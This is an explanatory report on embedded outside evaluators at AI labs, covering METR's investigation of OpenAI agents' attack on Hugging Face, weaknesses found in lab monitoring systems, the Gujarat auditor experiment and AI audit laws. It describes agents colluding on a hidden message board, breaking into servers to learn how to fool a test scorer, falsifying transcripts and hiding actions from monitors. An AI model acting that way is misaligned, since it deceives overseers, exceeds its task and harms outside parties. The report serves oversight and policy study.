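Outside commentators differ on how much to conclude from the assessment. Lorica considers the central finding significant but doubts how far it applies to complex real-world work. According to thezvi, the result should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

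thezvi also suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's evidence gives that forecast limited support. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. To get from there to full automation within a year, the acceleration would have to continue and spread to work that the index measures poorly.

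## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's research speed without running the company's unreleased models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR run their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The companies also shared private information, such as how they used the models internally.

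### The Frontier Risk Report and the first visits

METR examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them, including what harm they could do, why they might try, and whether they had the opportunity. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. METR also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes.

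METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly. Readers therefore saw only part of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

Embedded assessments, in which outsiders usually work in the developer's offices, are meant to answer questions that an evaluator can't answer by querying an internal model, such as whether the company would notice if that model misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, six months before Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

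METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

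OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, whose OpenAI laptops and other devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal any such removal.

### What the Hugging Face investigation found

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood were investigating OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

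*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different account of the motive. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

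Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the programs through the specified weakness, a flaw they did not intend. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in a system they all used to download software. On 8 July one agent set up a message board there, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it.

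Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct hidden data for any task. They did not submit it, because they believed the scoring software would also check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check that record, so submitting the data would probably have worked.

The agents instead spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would contain clues. On 11 July one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data, and about 700 agents took part in the attack that followed.

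Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer and less to steal answers. The evidence for this goes beyond what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Agents that could already produce the correct data had little use for an answer key, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents had mainly been trying to get the solutions, protecting the solutions better would help. METR's account suggests that OpenAI should worry more about impossible tasks and about agents' readiness to help one another cheat.

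Some agents even ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

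The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all of which looked like small tests of the technique. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. The clearest attempts to deceive people targeted Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions. The investigators could not rule out having missed worse examples.

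### How the investigators checked OpenAI's data

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts it had selected, and added about 200 more during the visit. The investigators received the full set of messages only late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

OpenAI invited the investigators back, and they tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts the investigators had been using covered a minority of the relevant activity.

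For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced another sample of messages and estimated that the agents in the new collection had written well over 95% of them. Some transcripts had gaps, so the collection covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This check is one of the best arguments for letting evaluators work on site. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a sensible way to find an attack, but the resulting sample was poor evidence of how 1,200 agents cooperated. The investigators discovered the problem because they could compare the transcripts with the messages, and they could fix it only because OpenAI agreed to give them more data. If OpenAI had stopped providing data after the first visit, the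 public would have had a much weaker report.

### What the investigation could not establish

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could study what the model had done but could not run experiments on it, such as testing whether an explicit warning would have stopped the agents or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

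The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and two million tokens (about 1.5 million words) would take a person about two and a half weeks of full-time reading. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

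Sol was an awkward choice because the other 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the agents look better behaved or more impressive than they were. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They thought a person with enough time would have done the work better. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the analysis was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

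OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. In a conference talk, the company had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either claim, or how the behaviour had arisen in training, a question METR had said such an investigation should answer.

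OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's work. The investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims. Where the two reports agree, they are not two independent findings, because OpenAI collected the data for both.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 of the private version's more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and removed some context about how it had trained the internal model. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

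A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. The commenter wanted something closer to the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

### Two promises and two sets of terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

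Negotiations over the details were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters. Anthropic later became more flexible. The concern about leaks is reasonable, and attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August (listed in METR's *Updates*) that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

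On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. It was also developing three levels of access for evaluators:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
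- At the second level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- At the third level, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those at the second. METR is at this level.

OpenAI announced the first phase of its own programme on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, which examines AI models and the tests that developers run on them, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity. thezvi quotes much of OpenAI's description of the work:

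| Evaluator | Subject | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for success) | Not reported |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
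| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Not reported |

OpenAI and METR had also provisionally agreed on a broader study of the company's monitoring, but they had not settled its scope.

The published terms are most detailed for Apollo, so the comparison below relies heavily on its agreement:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate subject for each evaluator |
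| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and documents, depending on the evaluator |
| Duration | Not reported | From six weeks to four months, where reported |
| Staff interviews | Not reported | Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Not reported | No access to Slack, where staff talk to one another |
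| Redaction | "Narrowly defined"; METR can challenge redactions publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Attestation | None reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the point independently |
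| Cooling-off period | None reported | None reported |

Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period that would stop evaluators from joining a competitor soon after an assessment, as one way to protect trade secrets. It could also protect independence if it covered jobs at the company being assessed, since an evaluator who hopes to work there may be reluctant to criticise it.

Anthropic's terms are hard to judge fully because its column has gaps, and the missing terms may be as restrictive as OpenAI's. But Anthropic has given METR clearer publication rights than OpenAI has given Transluce.

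### Criticism of OpenAI's pilot, and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected to the lack of Slack access and said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought evaluators needed these conversations because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

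Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as its article discloses.)

thezvi calls the four evaluators good choices and welcomes the work, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks that Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says this openly, and Goodfire may do useful work on those terms, but it is a second-party evaluator more than a third-party one.

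OpenAI told NPR in response that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

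This is a fair defence of a pilot, and OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. But the defence doesn't answer the complaint about Altman's promise. He had described access like an employee's, and few employees are limited to speaking with approved colleagues. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

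### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's restrictions on staff interviews drew more suspicion because the company had recently (around the start of October) dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

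Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

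Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers urged it to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was still committed to outside evaluation.

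Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, and there is only the researchers' word for what the company told them. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people for mishandling secrets, and it may not be free to give the details.

But the dismissals could harm later assessments even if they were justified. An employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job after working with METR can't tell which conversations are safe. Apollo's terms may also make employees cautious. To ask OpenAI to confirm something an employee said, Apollo has to tell the company what it heard. If OpenAI has approved only a few people to talk to Apollo, it could often guess who said it.

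### How good are the terms?

Charnock and colleagues, who mostly work at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that an embedded assessment has to settle:

1. What systems and practices do the evaluators examine?
2. How do they gather information?
3. How long do they stay?
4. When does the assessment take place?
5. What terms govern it?
6. What do they publish?
7. Who hears about a serious problem?

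On the first question, they recommend covering at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilot concentrates on alignment and covers some of the monitoring. None of the four evaluators focuses mainly on the restrictions on agents, although the Hugging Face attack began with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's remit at Anthropic looks broad enough to cover all three areas.

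Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access for gathering information as employees who do similar work, and to be given a reason whenever the company refuses a request. In October, METR similarly asked for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms come close to this but exclude model architecture. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

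METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's terms don't meet this condition. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a serious concern from talking to Apollo.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, because models and safeguards change quickly, and extra investigations after serious incidents. Amodei promised a continuing arrangement, while Apollo's and Transluce's placements at OpenAI are for fixed periods. Evaluators who visit for a fixed period can miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack, and an evaluator present throughout might have noticed this.

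Apollo's agreement is strongest on the sixth question, publication. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions limit its conclusions. These terms are better than those for the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring, under which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. METR had also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

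OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which leaves readers with little more than Apollo's word. Anthropic did this to much of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, a project that began before Anthropic announced its new terms. Transluce's agreement has a more basic weakness, which concerns internal-only models. Outsiders can't test these models, so they need an evaluator's results on them most.

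For serious problems, Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be responsible for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. It isn't clear that either company has agreed to this. A company may hesitate because an evaluator's findings could later appear in court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

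### Does working closely with a company make evaluators less independent?

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions while drafting it and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their main claims.

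The evaluators still contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and publicly described how incomplete the first data had been. METR's on-site researchers also found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. These results count against the idea that evaluators who work in a company's offices simply adopt its view.

They are weaker evidence about what evaluators leave out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from all of METR's published work on the company's internal systems, so the public sees only the criticism that remains after any removals. An evaluator may also soften a sentence before the company asks, and readers could not detect this. METR deserves credit for admitting that such pressures had affected its choices.

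Working on site clearly improved the evidence. The investigators covered a minority of the agents' activity on the first visit and more than 90% of it by the third, and they could ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had put the data together. They would probably have learned much less from testing a finished model remotely.

The greater threat to independence is that evaluators need the company's permission to return. OpenAI chose the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered, decided what data to provide and invited the investigators back twice. It might not invite a critical evaluator again. Agreeing on access before an incident would reduce this pressure. Using several evaluators would also help, because a company could not easily avoid criticism by dropping one. Inspectors in nuclear power and banking also work on site, as Charnock and colleagues point out, but the law gives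 them access even if the company disliked their last report.

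## Who pays and chooses the evaluator: a pollution-audit experiment and the AI audit laws

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to judge it leniently. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how much this affects evaluations of AI. Economists have run one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of changing that arrangement for about half of the factories.

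### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Factories also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

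Even so, regulators, auditors and factories told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

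- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these rechecks.

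To score accuracy, the economists calculated the following for each pollutant and then averaged the results:

Δ = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) / standard deviation of recheck readings

For example, the legal limit on one measure of organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre. At factories whose waste water was not treated further elsewhere, the rechecks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 29 for an average factory would have been about 0.8 standard deviations too low. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

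### What changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. The auditors probably made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. If factories had been aiming for that range to save money, the rechecks would have clustered there too.

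Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that, under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system. This may be the most useful result for AI evaluation, because it suggests that an evaluator's good character is not enough to ensure honest reports.

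About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories in the new system. For the measure of organic waste above, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance.

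Only the worst polluters cut their pollution much. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Because the economists introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors.

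### What could carry over to AI

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A few rich companies build the most capable models, and a public body could collect fees from them and pay evaluators the same amount whatever they found. In the Gujarat trial, the economists raised the money themselves, so it did not test this exact arrangement, but the most important feature seems to be that the factory could not withhold the auditor's fee.

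Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they did similar work. AI has a few dozen evaluators with different specialities, so an official who needed a test of biological knowledge could not send just any of them. Evaluators also take time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, which would suit AI better than a new evaluator for every model.

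The rechecks would be the hardest part to apply to AI. Pollution auditors and recheckers measured the same substances at the same outlets with the same standard methods, but AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The model may also no longer be available to recheck. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could repeat the investigation with experiments on it.

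A second team could still recheck some of the work by rerunning a random sample of tasks on a saved checkpoint or rescoring a sample of transcripts, if the developer were required to keep both. This would catch careless scoring and invented results, but not a poor choice of test. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second team could be risky in AI, because a team that found something unexpected might lose money for reporting it.

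Two other differences limit the comparison. First, nothing in the AI cases so far resembles the routine fabrication in Gujarat, and METR has publicly contradicted both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 80% improvement doesn't show how much AI evaluations would improve. Second, Gujarat had a regulator that punished the worst offenders. More honest reports on AI models might change little if nobody had the power to act on them.

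### Who funds AI evaluators now

METR, a nonprofit supported by donations, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It does accept free use of the companies' models.

By refusing fees, METR removes the most direct way for a company to reward a favourable report. But it still depends on companies to give it access for future evaluations. It could pay for its own tokens on public models, but no one sells access to unreleased models.

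Donations can also create doubts about an evaluator's independence. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous might also prefer alarming results, so a nonprofit can face pressure opposite to that on a paid contractor.

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a commercial evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, which should make it less dependent on one client.

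Accenture and Anthropic also set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers use the product it evaluates, and a damaging finding could lose it sales as well as the evaluation contract.

On the day the companies announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, though that depends on what counts as "significant". Anthropic has said it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

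Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it needs neither fees nor donations. But the government can cut its budget or change its priorities. Public funding does not guarantee access to models either. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

A developer can also gain influence by paying for the test itself rather than for an evaluation of a particular model, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

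In the Gujarat trial, a factory could not turn away its assigned auditor, whereas an AI developer can turn away any evaluator, no matter who pays. Changing how evaluators are funded would therefore solve only part of the problem unless a law also gave them access.

### What the new rules require

Several American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws as they stood in October. The paper uses "independent verification organisation" to mean a licensed body of outside experts that checks an AI system against set criteria. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice, as published in July 2025, and the White House Accord.

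| Rule | What it requires | Who chooses or approves evaluators | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No approving authority specified; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Verification organisations need state approval by 2028; developers need not use them | The state's Government Operations Agency approves them | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
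| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five organisations | The state selects them | Risks of AI systems, against state standards |
| EU code of practice, published July 2025 | Developers that sign it must use outside evaluators, with some exceptions | The developer appoints them | Systemic risks of the most advanced models |
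| White House Accord, September 2026 | An external auditor, by voluntary commitment | Not reported | Not reported |

Illinois has the strongest requirement of the American laws because large developers will have to undergo an annual audit. But Gujarat's old audits were also compulsory, and they failed because factories could choose a lenient auditor. Whether Illinois avoids this problem depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover either question, or who will see the results.

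The requirement that auditors be "financially independent" might forbid them from taking fees from the developer, or it might forbid only owning the developer's shares and selling it other services. Under the weaker reading, a developer could still hire the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

California's SB 813 will help outsiders recognise qualified evaluators, but official approval doesn't stop evaluators from competing to please clients. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid these government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another. Investors trusted ratings that hid the risk of bad mortgages. An approved AI evaluator could mislead people in a similar way, because approval would make a lenient report more convincing.

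Companies that pass verification in Connecticut can use it as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer and to prefer an evaluator likely to pass them.

The European code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes any available reports from its outside evaluators, but the public may get only a summary. The AI Office therefore sees more of the evidence than readers of a system card do. But the developer still appoints the evaluator, and the exception for a failed search could often apply while so few evaluators are qualified.

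The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives outsiders the least to rely on. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no one can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues classify it as self-regulation, the present system in which companies largely choose and pay for their own evaluations.

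Congress has considered stricter rules. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that a focus on catastrophes would neglect more common harms, such as those from a system that screens job applicants.

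### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can both meet a legal requirement and still give very different grounds for confidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear:

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system.
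- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** auditors take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, working practices and risks.
- **AAL-4** auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They do not think anyone can yet audit at the upper two levels.

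METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to fit AAL-1, since METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true. Its assessment of Anthropic's research speed came closer to AAL-2 because it covered much of the company's research and used a lot of internal data, though METR still had to trust most of Anthropic's numbers.

The levels measure how far an audit can be trusted, not how safe a model is. Even an AAL-4 audit might find that a company was completely honest about its tests, when the model had recognised that it was being tested and behaved well. A high level could also falsely reassure readers who forget that models change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

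A deep audit can still be lenient if the company picked the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practical problems well but work for organisations that could gain from more demand for audits.

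### Should someone else assign the evaluator?

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system similar to the one in Gujarat. A law would make AI companies pay into a fund, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. An independent administrator would then choose and pay the evaluators. Candidates would submit a plan describing the question, the methods and the access they need, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could not choose its evaluator, but it could object to one that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills.

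The fund would pay evaluators for each agreed stage of work they completed, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These repeats are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks.

Drug regulation separates payment from control in a similar way. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but they can't take a drug to a different regulator if they dislike the decision. A voluntary fund separates them less. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

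One objection is cost. The Gujarat system cost about $1,300 per factory, with estimated benefits of $7,300, although the economists call these figures tentative. An AI evaluation can take several specialists many weeks. But Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so the largest developers can afford to contribute to a fund. Smaller companies would need lower fees. The burden of delayed releases and staff time would be harder to share.

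The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for AI companies or belong to the same professional circles as people who work there. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave even fewer. If only two teams could test a model for a particular danger, choosing one at random would hardly surprise the developer, and each team would expect to work with the same company again.

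Training more evaluators would help, but rushing to fill positions could produce bad audits. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, the same year as California's deadline for approving organisations, so demand could rise before there are enough good evaluators. An administrator could begin by assigning teams from a short list and rotating them every few years. This would give companies less control than they have now while still allowing for differences between evaluators.

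Critics could also say that it is too early to set standards. Gujarat's auditors had legal pollution limits to check against and standard instruments, but nobody has yet established how to certify AI evaluators or which methods are valid, as Kalkar and colleagues accept. A law that specified today's tests could soon require scores on benchmarks that every new model passes. Official checklists might reward evaluators for completing forms instead of looking for new dangers.

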